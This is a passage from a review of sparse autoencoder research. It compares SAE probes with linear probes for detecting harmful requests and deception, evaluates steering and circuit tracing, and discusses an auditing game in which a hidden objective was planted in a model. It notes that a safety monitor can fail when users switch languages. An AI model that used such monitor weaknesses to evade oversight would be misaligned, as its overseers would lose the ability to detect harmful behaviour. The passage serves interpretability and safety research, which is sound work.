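*B* is the set of baselines and *S* is the set of SAE probes. $m_B$ is the baseline with the best validation score, and $m_{B \cup S}$ is the method with the best validation score among both baselines and SAE probes. These two methods are then compared on the test data. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 in the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 in validation and 0.87 in the test. Adding SAEs would then lower the test score by 0.02, because the SAE probe would be chosen over the baseline. If the methods had been chosen by test score instead, adding SAEs could never have lowered the result, and some SAE probes that scored well by chance would have looked like real improvements.

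With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. That was no surprise, since the dense probes had all the data they needed. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to be more useful in four difficult conditions:

- Scarce data: as few as two training examples.
- Unbalanced classes: between 5% and 95% of the examples positive.
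- Wrong labels: up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- Changed inputs: test examples altered in some way, such as by translation, for eight of the tasks.

Adding SAE probes gave no average improvement at any level of data scarcity or class imbalance. The quiver test doesn't work when labels are wrong or inputs have changed, because the validation data no longer resembles the test data. For those two conditions, the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average in both.

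One of the changed tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", shows how an SAE probe can fail. One latent detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The latent was most active on the English phrase and didn't fire on the French one at all. A monitor for something more serious could fail in the same way if users switched languages.

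Kantamneni and colleagues also examined an earlier experiment in which Bricken and others found that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting misuse of biology. That experiment used each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they switched to the highest strength, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%, but the baselines still used only the last token. When they added a baseline that learned how much weight to give each token, the share fell to 8.7%.

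Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when they looked for a stronger baseline. This discouraged them because they had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines.

They did find one case where a single latent had an advantage. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, about 25% of the labels are wrong, according to a majority vote of three language models. On the mislabelled sentences, a latent for ungrammatical text matched the vote far more often than logistic regression did. This fits the original argument for SAEs, because a classifier with one latent and one threshold is too simple to learn many of the labellers' mistakes. But the two methods had about the same accuracy on the whole test set, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

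Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found that newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### Monitoring results from 2026

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares SAE latents with raw activations for detecting deception in Gemma 2 27B, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. For most datasets and probe types, the latents did as well as the activations or slightly worse. The main exception was a set of examples that pressured the model to do harm, where the latents improved some probes. The gap is smaller than in the DeepMind experiment, but the result gives engineers little reason to train an SAE for this purpose.

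*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) warns against concluding that linear probes are good enough just because they beat SAEs, mainly because probes may fail on text that combines features in ways that didn't occur in training. Take the earlier example of a model with features for "in French" at (1,0) and "about law" at (0,1), and suppose it also has a genuine third feature at (0.6,0.8). A probe could detect the third feature by adding the two numbers in the activation and flagging any total above 1.2. This works as long as the features appear one at a time, since the totals are 1, 1 and 1.4. But a French legal text at (1,1) has a total of 2, so the probe flags it even though the third feature is absent.

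No linear probe can classify all four cases correctly. The SAE encoder from the earlier example makes the same mistake, because its third latent also fires on (1,1). *Stop Probing, Start Coding* argues that probes and SAEs both fail on new combinations, and that methods computing a sparse description separately for each input are more likely to solve the problem. Two dimensions are too few for such methods to help here, but real models have thousands. Smith and colleagues' dense probe worked very well on new kinds of prompt, so this weakness doesn't always appear, though a probe that does best on one changed test set may still fail on another.

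### Steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared twelve ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. It used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts taken from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples for the methods that learn from them. The steered model then responded to ten ordinary instructions, five for choosing the steering strength and five for the final score.

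Another language model judged each response from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it included the concept (*c*), whether it followed the instruction (*i*) and whether it was fluent (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

A response rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. A fluent and relevant answer that leaves out the concept therefore scores 0, as does one that mentions the concept but ignores the instruction. This is a reasonable standard for practical steering, but it makes low averages hard to interpret. An average of 0.165 could mean that 11% of the responses scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0.

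Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detected the concepts. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent that the concept's label came from | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
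| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Difference in means subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it.

Prompting was the best way to steer. Companies train chat models to follow instructions, so the gap between prompting and SAEs shouldn't be treated as a measure of how well SAEs capture concepts. Still, an engineer who wants the model to write about baseball can simply ask it to. SAEs also steered less well than the difference in means, a direction that anyone can compute from a modest set of examples.

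The detection scores suggest that the SAEs performed poorly partly because of their labels. The latent that a label came from was often poor at detecting the concept the label named. When Wu and colleagues instead used the training examples to choose a latent, the average AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the same SAE usually contained a much better detector. They acknowledge that automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this explains at least part of the poor performance. The detection task also seems rather easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

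However, the better detectors didn't steer better. Linear probes are a stronger example, with nearly the best score for detection and one of the worst for steering. This agrees with Arad and colleagues' findings about individual latents.

Researchers have since improved the SAE scores by choosing latents for their effects on the output, as Arad and colleagues did with their filter. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* selects latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's next-token predictions, and reports that the score on Gemma 2 2B rose from 0.133 to 0.328. Prompting scored about 0.7 on that model in Wu and colleagues' tests.

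*From Input to Output* (2026) accounts for the concepts that such filters discard by measuring the steering score at every level of coverage, from a few concepts up to all 500. An AI agent describes both what activates a latent and what the latent does to the output, and a language model then judges whether the latent is suitable for steering. Averaged over all levels of coverage, this selection scored 23.2% higher than using every latent and 30.5% higher than Arad and colleagues' filter, so their filter did about 6% worse than no filter on this measure. Using every latent scored 0.140, so the new selection would average about 0.17, still far below prompting.

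In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give the strongest defence of SAEs for steering. They ignored the automatic labels and used posts from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums, where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". For every latent and tag, they measured how well the tag could be predicted from the share of a post's tokens that activated the latent. They dropped rare tags and latents with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

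With these latents and labels, steering Gemma 2 9B worked about as well on several forums as LoRA had in the original tests, where LoRA scored about 0.6 on that model. It worked well even in a layer that the researchers hadn't used to develop the method. Prompting still did better, and its scores also rose, perhaps because the tags were simpler concepts than the automatic labels. Simpler concepts can't fully explain the SAEs' improvement, though, because the selected latents nearly matched prompting on the part of the score that measures whether the response included the concept, while latents with automatic labels scored well below it.

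This shows that some latents steer well towards the concept they detect. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, so we can't conclude that an SAE will have a good latent for a concept chosen in advance. They think SAE steering is less suitable for commercial use, because it damages the model in a controlled way. They find it more useful in research, for checking that a label describes what the latent does and isn't an accident of one dataset.

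Jørgensen and Hansen also found that removing the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier evidence that good detectors are often poor at steering. The results may differ because Jørgensen and Hansen chose latents that fire throughout posts on a topic, while Arad and colleagues looked at how latents respond to particular tokens.

### What did the probing experiments test?

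The DeepMind team gave their probing results as one reason for putting less work into SAEs, which led to a public exchange between Neel Nanda, a team member, and Sam Marks, who had used SAEs to trace circuits. Nanda said that people had once hoped SAEs would give a complete list of clearly separated concepts, and that such a list should have done better at detecting harmful requests. Marks disagreed, arguing that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts people understand, probes that used a few of its latents might not work much better than dense probes on unfamiliar data.

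A little algebra shows why. Suppose a dense probe uses the direction *w*, so its score for an activation *x* is *w*·*x* plus a constant. If $d_i$ is the direction of latent *i*, $f_i$ is its strength, and *e* is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, then:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} (w \cdot d_i)\,f_i + w \cdot e$$

For a perfect SAE, *e* is zero. A probe on all the latents could then copy the dense probe exactly by giving each latent the weight $w \cdot d_i$, but that might require small weights on thousands of latents. A 20-latent probe has to drop nearly all of these terms, and whether it can still do as well depends on the concept. If harmful intent is a mixture of hundreds of the model's features, 20 latents won't be enough, however good the SAE is.

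In Marks's view, the experiment therefore tested the more general idea that classifiers work better on unfamiliar data if they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He thought the idea might have been true and the negative result was worth having, but that the result counted against interpretability in general more than against SAEs.

Nanda replied that the experiment was only one of several reasons he changed his mind, and that people care about detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy if SAEs had come a close second. But he wrote that a large gap "implies failure to find the right concepts", either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAEs are bad.

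A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post considered the possibility that the model has a slightly different concept, "schmarmful" intent, which has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as the dataset's creators defined it. An SAE that recovered this concept perfectly would have found what the model uses. But the two concepts might agree less often on unfamiliar prompts. Suppose they agree on 98% of the training prompts but only 80% of the unfamiliar ones. A perfect latent for the model's concept would then get a fifth of the unfamiliar prompts wrong, while a dense probe could combine other information to match the human labels more closely.

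The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs can predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request, because a person's definition of harm wouldn't affect the score. This would be a better test of feature recovery, although it would still favour dense probes if refusal depended on many features.

The dense probe's success on the changed set makes this explanation a little less likely. If harmful intent were a vague human category with no simple counterpart in the model, we might not expect a single direction to track it so well under new conditions. Smith and colleagues were also surprised by the probe's success. But the model may not use the direction that the probe found, so the commenter could still be right.

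Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments are open to similar objections. One reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argued that even an ideal SAE might have done badly, because the researchers used the same layer for every task. The model might not represent the relevant concept there, or might not represent it as a direction at all, while the baselines could still do fairly well by combining many weak clues. Someone who replied doubted that the choice of layer made much difference. They accepted that SAEs might be capturing the model's concepts and "not the things we want", but pointed out that this would still make SAEs much less useful in practice.

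### Usefulness and feature recovery

Smith and colleagues listed four explanations for why their SAE probes did badly, and thought that several probably applied. All four are bad news for anyone who wants a monitor, but only two suggest that the SAE failed to recover the model's features:

| Possible explanation | A problem for monitoring? | Evidence against feature recovery? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent isn't a simple combination of the model's concepts | Yes | No |
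| The SAE hasn't separated the relevant concepts cleanly | Yes | Yes |
| The SAE has no latents for some relevant concepts | Yes | Yes |
| The SAE represents accidental patterns as clearly as relevant concepts | Yes, unless people remove those latents | No |

Finding that a probe relies on accidental patterns in its training data doesn't show that an SAE failed to recover the model's features, because the model may well represent those patterns. If a model recognises question marks, a perfect SAE for it should have a latent for them, and a probe might rely on that latent if question marks happened to predict the label in the training data.

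Nanda's reply is therefore convincing about usefulness. An engineer who has to block harmful requests will miss the same ones whether the fault lies in the SAE or in the model's concepts. If the engineer has labelled examples, the evidence clearly favours a linear probe over current SAEs, and the probe needs much less compute. Most of this evidence comes from Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope SAEs, though, and better SAEs might narrow the gap.

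The recommendation depends on having those labelled examples. Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable when people can't get data that isolates the thing they care about. His example is the biased classifier of professors and nurses described earlier. A person can read the latents' labels and remove the latents related to gender, without any examples that separate gender from profession. Marks considers this a fair test, unlike restricting a probe to a few latents. But he acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, so this task was easier than it looked. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise often, since people could spend the effort on collecting better data instead of on interpretability.

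Marks's objection is convincing about feature recovery, at least for probes with a few latents. But a perfect SAE would lose nothing when probes use the full reconstruction, however people define harm and however many features the concept involves, so the drop of 0.048 there does show that the SAE was missing something. We already knew from reconstruction errors that SAEs are incomplete. The new finding is that the missing part contains information people want, but this doesn't show whether the SAE's latents match the model's features.

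The "living room" latent is equally ambiguous. If the model uses one feature for living rooms in both languages and the SAE found only the English part, the latent would count against feature recovery. But if the model has a separate feature for the English phrase, the latent may match it exactly. Researchers would have to find out how the model handles the two languages to tell which is the case.

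Steering scores are even weaker evidence about feature recovery. An SAE latent may fail to steer because its label is wrong, as seems to have happened often in Wu and colleagues' tests, or because it matches a feature that the model uses to recognise a concept but not to write about it. Successful steering doesn't prove recovery either, since ReFT-r1, whose directions were trained for steering, steered much better than SAEs.

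## Can circuit tracing and the discovery of unknown concepts be tested without known answers?

Researchers have no known answers against which to test circuit tracing or the discovery of unknown concepts. They can score a monitor because they know which prompts are harmful, and a steering method because they know which concept the output should contain. But nobody has the correct diagram of how a language model chooses a verb, and a concept that someone could list in advance wouldn't be unknown. Researchers therefore need other evidence that a circuit or a discovery is right.

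### From latents to a circuit

A circuit's nodes are parts of the model, and its edges are the effects of one part on another. The nodes in earlier circuits were mostly neurons or attention heads (which move information from one token to another), and both are hard to interpret. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE latents instead. They trained SAEs on every layer of Pythia-70M and studied how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

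Take the inputs "The teacher", which calls for "is", and "The teachers", which calls for "are". Let *m* be the model's preference for "are" over "is", measured as a difference in log probabilities. To find out how much a latent matters, researchers can run the model on "The teacher", change the latent's strength from *a* to the value *a′* that it has on "The teachers", and see how much *m* changes:

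$$\text{effect} = m(x \mid a \to a') - m(x)$$

This takes a separate run for each latent, and there are far too many latents. A cheaper method estimates the effect from the slope of *m*, which one backward pass through the model gives for all latents at once:

$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a)$$

The estimate fails when *m* doesn't change linearly with the latent's strength. Suppose a latent increases *m* only by the amount its strength exceeds 1. Raising the strength from 0 to 2 changes *m* by 1, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. Averaging the slope over ten points between the two values gives 0.5, so the estimate becomes 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is correct. Marks and colleagues found the simple estimate too low in the early layers and used the averaged version.

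They then built the circuit in three steps:

1. They split each activation into latents and the SAE's reconstruction error. Every latent and every error, at each token, is a possible node.
2. They estimated each node's effect on *m*, averaged it over many pairs of sentences, and kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold.
3. They estimated the effects that pass from one node through another in a similar way, and kept the largest as edges.

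To test the circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

*m*(*C*) is the average result with only the circuit working normally, *m*(*M*) is the result for the full model, and *m*(∅) is the result with every node set to its average. A perfect circuit scores 1.

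A high score doesn't mean that the circuit includes everything relevant. If the model had two separate paths, either of which was enough to choose the verb, a circuit containing only one of them would score 1. So Marks and colleagues also tested the model with the circuit's nodes removed. With two such paths, the rest of the model would still score 1, but it should score 0 if the circuit includes everything relevant.

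Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons explained only half. Removing a few of the circuit's nodes destroyed performance, while doing the same with neurons required removing hundreds. But some of the nodes were errors, and one error node can contain far more information than one neuron. When the researchers removed the errors from the model's main stream of activations, performance collapsed, so part of the circuit's high score comes from nodes that nobody can interpret.

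The circuits people read are also less faithful than the best ones. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until only 86 nodes were left, few enough to label by hand. These nodes seemed to follow a sensible procedure: some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause that separates it from the verb, and the number information then moves to the end of that clause. But the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so about four-fifths of the performance depended on nodes outside it.

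### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's researchers replaced the SAEs with transcoders, a related method. An SAE describes an activation but not how the model computed it. A transcoder takes the activation that enters a block of neurons and predicts the block's output, also using a few latents at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's block and every later block.

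Their attribution graphs explain why a model produced a particular token in response to a particular prompt. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible outputs. For a source latent *s* and a target latent *t*, the edge is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's strength and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection between them. A latent with strength 2 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1 to its target. The edges into a latent add up exactly to its total input, because the researchers hold fixed the other parts of the model that aren't linear, including the attention patterns that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. They then remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

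Ameisen and colleagues first tested whether the transcoder's latents could replace the neurons altogether. In an 18-layer research model, the version with latents chose the same next token as the original for 50% of the prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

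To explain the original model's output, the researchers add the missing part back as error nodes. This guarantees that the outputs match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Two other scores measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from latents or tokens, and the replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt.

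The second score is stricter because errors can enter at every step. Suppose 80% of the output's input comes from latents and 20% from errors, and 80% of those latents' input comes from the prompt and 20% from errors. The completeness score is 0.80, but only 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of the influence on the output comes from the prompt. On one prompt, the actual scores were 0.80 and 0.61. With separate transcoders for each layer, they were 0.78 and 0.37.

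Cross-layer transcoders get better replacement scores partly because they give shorter paths, but a shorter path can be a less accurate account of the mechanism. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen latents in successive layers, while the cross-layer version combined them in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it misrepresents how the original model works if that model does go through those steps.

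### Testing a graph by intervention

Researchers can test an attribution graph's predictions about the original model by changing the model's activations. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also had a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

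If the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They had chosen the labels and groups before seeing the results of their interventions, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit them.

Their study of rhyming poems tested a more surprising prediction, that Claude chooses a rhyme before it starts the line. Claude wrote a line ending in "grab it" and followed it with one ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. The researchers suppressed these latents and those for "habit", and activated latents for "green". This changed the probability of the final word, but only when they did it at the line break. This is good evidence that the model sometimes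 chooses a rhyme in advance. They found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, which could mean that the model doesn't always plan or that the transcoder missed some plans.

The evidence from arithmetic is more mixed. For "36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found one path that calculated the last digit and others that estimated the size of the sum. When they suppressed the latents for the 6, the model answered 98, as though it had kept the tens digit of 95 and taken the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. They advise against reading too much into the exact numbers.

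Interventions can also succeed when a latent has the wrong label. Ameisen and colleagues thought a latent responded to any sum ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Under either label, suppressing the latent should disturb the answer to 36+59. Testing 27+48 would distinguish the labels, because the sum ends in 5 but the numbers don't end in 6 and 9. The researchers found the mistake because they could see the latent's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They can't list every possible input for a concept such as refusal, where they expect their labels to be worse.

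Some successful predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. Lindsey and colleagues usually change whole groups of latents at once, often strongly, and choose the layers where this has the largest effect. Their procedure also holds part of the model fixed, so some latents are certain to respond as the graph predicts. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested many connections that were not hand-picked. The strength of one latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the second latent changed when the first was removed. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the version described by the graph. The effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew substantially over further layers. This suggests that the graphs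 are reasonably accurate about nearby effects and much less accurate about long chains of effects, which are often what people want explained.

Interventions don't reveal what is missing from a graph either. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later contains "Aunt" again, the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the name appeared earlier. It doesn't explain why the model attended to that name, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. In the graph for a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

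Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. The Dallas and poem experiments are good evidence about the prompts they used, but an auditor with a new prompt should expect to learn less than the published examples suggest.

### Planting a cue for people to remove

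Researchers can create a known answer by planting something in a model, then check whether a method handles it correctly. Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT this way, a method in which a person reads the latents in a classifier's circuit and removes the irrelevant ones. They planted a gender cue in a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses, the same kind of biased classifier that *SAEBench* later used.

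The classifier's circuit contained 67 latents. Marks and colleagues examined the texts that activated each latent and the words it promoted, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. They could also retrain the classifier afterwards on the same biased data. Finally, they tested it on a separate set of biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

A later blog post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, tried the much simpler method of deleting pronouns and titles such as "she" and "Mr" before training the classifier. The table combines its results with those of Marks and colleagues. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession the classifier got wrong most often.

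| Method | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Removing only 10 latents for individual tokens | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Removing only the other 45 latents | 84% | 58.5% |
| Deleting gendered words, classifier on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
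| Deleting gendered words, classifier on layer 4 | 86.5% | not given |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The concept bottleneck is an alternative method in which the classifier's only input is how closely a text matches each concept on a list. Like SHIFT, it needs no balanced training data. Marks and colleagues also tried to use neurons in place of latents but could interpret essentially none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which neurons to remove, accuracy reached only 75.5%.

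SHIFT worked better than the alternatives that Marks and colleagues tried, but deleting a few kinds of word worked just as well as SHIFT. Most of SHIFT's benefit came from ten latents at the very start of the model, before it does anything beyond looking up each token. Those latents may have done little more than identify gendered words.

The comparison depends on the layer. Marks and colleagues used layer 4, where deleting words did worse than SHIFT with retraining. An engineer could use layer 1 instead, but without balanced data to test on, they might not know that it was better.

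Replying to the post, Marks distinguished between showing that a method works as intended and showing that it beats the alternatives. The experiment still shows that SHIFT works as intended, because it could have failed if removing the latents had left enough information about gender for the classifier to keep using. He agreed that the experiment no longer shows that SHIFT beats the alternatives, and worried that SHIFT might fail wherever deleting words fails. He thought there was very weak evidence that it would work more generally.

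He also mentioned that SHIFT has the advantage of being able to expose a cue nobody has noticed, whereas people have to know about gender before they can delete gendered words. That seems right in principle, but this experiment didn't test it, because the people who judged the latents had designed the biased data and knew what to look for. A better test would hide the cue from the judges and use one that doesn't depend on particular words. The blog post suggests trying SHIFT on a deception probe, or on a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) that favours flattery.

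### Hiding an objective

In the auditing game that Marks and others ran in 2025, teams had to find an objective that the organisers had hidden in a language model. SAEs at first seemed the best method, but Marks later wrote that semantic search had proved a good baseline. Semantic search finds texts by meaning instead of exact words, so an auditor can use it to look for suspicious patterns in a model's training data.

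Marks took this mainly as a sign that understanding training data without looking inside the model is easier than he had realised, and that people therefore need interpretability less often. He didn't think it showed much about faults in SAEs. An auditor who has the model but not its training data couldn't use semantic search, so SAEs might still be valuable then. But a company auditing its own model usually has both, and would need a reason to choose SAEs, the more expensive method.

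Planted objectives let organisers measure success without judging whether an explanation sounds plausible. They are less useful for measuring false discoveries. Suppose a team reports ten unusual properties of a model, and one is the planted objective. The other nine might be real properties that the organisers didn't know about, or they might be mistakes. Unless the organisers limit the number of guesses, a tool that produces more of them has a better chance of including the right one.

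A planted objective may also be easier to find than a natural one. The organisers have to train it into the model, and the documents they use could make it unusually easy to trace. An objective that emerged gradually from ordinary training might not be traceable to a small set of documents. It might also have no single latent, in which case we would learn little about either method from success with the planted objective.

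### Finding concepts that nobody listed

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs are better suited to finding unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Detection and steering, where SAEs have mostly lost to simpler methods, start with a concept someone has already chosen, whereas discovery produces the concept as its result. They make the same distinction in a version of the paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

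Their best evidence comes from an earlier study of hypothesis generation that several of them did. They wanted to find out, for instance, which properties of a news headline predict how many people engage with it. They first converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, and trained an SAE on the embeddings. They then selected latents that predicted engagement and asked a language model to label them. Each label became a hypothesis of the form "headlines that contain this concept receive more engagement".

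They compared this with selecting numbers directly from the embeddings, asking a language model for hypotheses, counting short phrases, and using topic models, which group words that tend to occur together. The SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than any of these, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. This is a proper comparison with rival methods on the same task. It doesn't show that the SAE found the features of a language model, but someone studying headlines doesn't need that.

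Peng and colleagues argue that unreliable latents do less harm in discovery because researchers can check each concept afterwards. A simple example supports this, at least for latents that miss cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 headlines are about protests and get 120 clicks on average, while the other 900 get 100. A perfect protest latent would show a difference of 20 clicks. A latent that fired on only 40 of the protest headlines would make a poor monitor, but it would still show a difference of about 19. Researchers could then have people label all the headlines and test the hypothesis properly.

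False alarms matter more, because if the latent also fired on 80 headlines about other things, the difference would fall to about 5 clicks, and the researcher might never notice it. Checking the hypotheses that an SAE produces can't reveal the ones it missed, either because a latent was too noisy or because the SAE had no latent for the concept. Researchers could partly test for this by planting an effect in the data, such as extra clicks for headlines on one subject, and seeing whether the method finds it.

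Researchers also need to repeat the test on new data. If they test 1,000 latents that have nothing to do with engagement, about 50 will pass the usual 5% test of significance by chance. Only two or three of those 50 should pass again on new headlines. Hypotheses that pass both tests are probably real correlations in that kind of text, although protest headlines might still get more clicks for some other reason, such as appearing on busier days.

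For circuits, the corresponding check is to repeat the analysis on new prompts. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Each latent seemed to cover only some of the contexts where the word fits, so a circuit found on one prompt may use different latents on the next, even if the model does something similar in both.

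Other teams can also repeat the method on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced tools that let anyone produce attribution graphs for several models with public weights. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. Replication makes it less likely that a result depends on one team's model or code. But if the method leaves something out, as the original graphs left out how attention patterns form, every team that uses it will miss the same thing.

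Peng and colleagues' distinction fits most of the results, but there are two possible reasons for this. SAEs may really be better at discovery, or discovery tasks may be harder to fail. Detection tasks have right answers, so an SAE's weakness shows up as a lower score than a probe's. Peng and colleagues' second example of successful discovery is Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Interventions confirmed some of its findings, but the Dallas and poem experiments don't show whether another method would have found the same things. The headline study is more convincing on this point because it compared SAEs with other methods that could have done better.

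SHIFT also complicates the distinction because it acted successfully on a known concept. Marks thinks that perhaps only 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from discovering unexpected problems, and that more comes from cases like this one, where people lack data that isolates the concept.

### Saving time

Even if a simpler method could eventually find the same concept, an SAE might find it sooner. To test this, researchers would have to count the time spent preparing the SAE as well as the time spent using it. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, for Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B with a larger transcoder. A company could use the same transcoder for many investigations, but each new prompt requires a new graph, which takes considerable time and effort to understand.

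In the exchange with Marks, a member of the DeepMind team said it was unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than rival techniques, especially those that need only the model's inputs and outputs and no substantial preparation. For example, an auditor can question a model directly within minutes. The researcher thought such methods often give good enough explanations today but may not in the future, and still considered interpretability worth pursuing because of that possibility.

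Speed is also hard to interpret when nobody knows the right answer. If two auditors each stop once an explanation satisfies them, the faster one may just be easier to satisfy. When the organisers have planted an objective, they can time how long each auditor takes to find it. For a real model, they would have to wait for each explanation to pass an intervention or a test on new data, and include that time too.

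## Did the standard of success change, and was the change justified?

Between 2022 and 2025, researchers changed the construct, the measure and the passing mark used to judge SAEs. In the earlier school test example, the school would change the construct if it assessed reading instead of mathematics, the measure if it replaced the forty word problems with an oral examination, and the passing mark if it required 30 correct answers instead of 25.

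### From planted features to practical tasks

The team at Conjecture considered a sparse autoencoder successful if it recovered nearly all the planted features. Nobody could check that in a real language model, so other researchers needed a substitute.

In a 2024 update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to train SAEs on larger models and to do more basic research on the method. To check SAEs against known answers, the team tried them on small models built from human-written programs, but struggled to compress these models enough to create superposition. It also tried one of Elhage and colleagues' toy models, but found it too simple to be an interesting stand-in for a language model. The remaining measures were L0 and loss recovered, which took little compute, and automated interpretation, which the team considered useful but possibly biased.

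The standard of success changed with these measures. A new design was now a success if it reconstructed activations better than older designs at the same L0. In its update, the team announced a forthcoming design that seemed to be a moderate improvement by this standard.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), a Google DeepMind team wrote that it had made significant tactical errors by measuring progress this way. It had started working on SAEs because they might provide an interpretable representation of any activation. Six months after Bricken and colleagues' paper, the team had learned little about whether they could. Zero error seemed unrealistic, and the team didn't know how to interpret an error that was lower but not zero. If a new design cuts the unexplained variance from 20% to 15%, for example, it is hard to tell whether the method is getting closer to its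 goal unless someone can say what the reduction makes possible.

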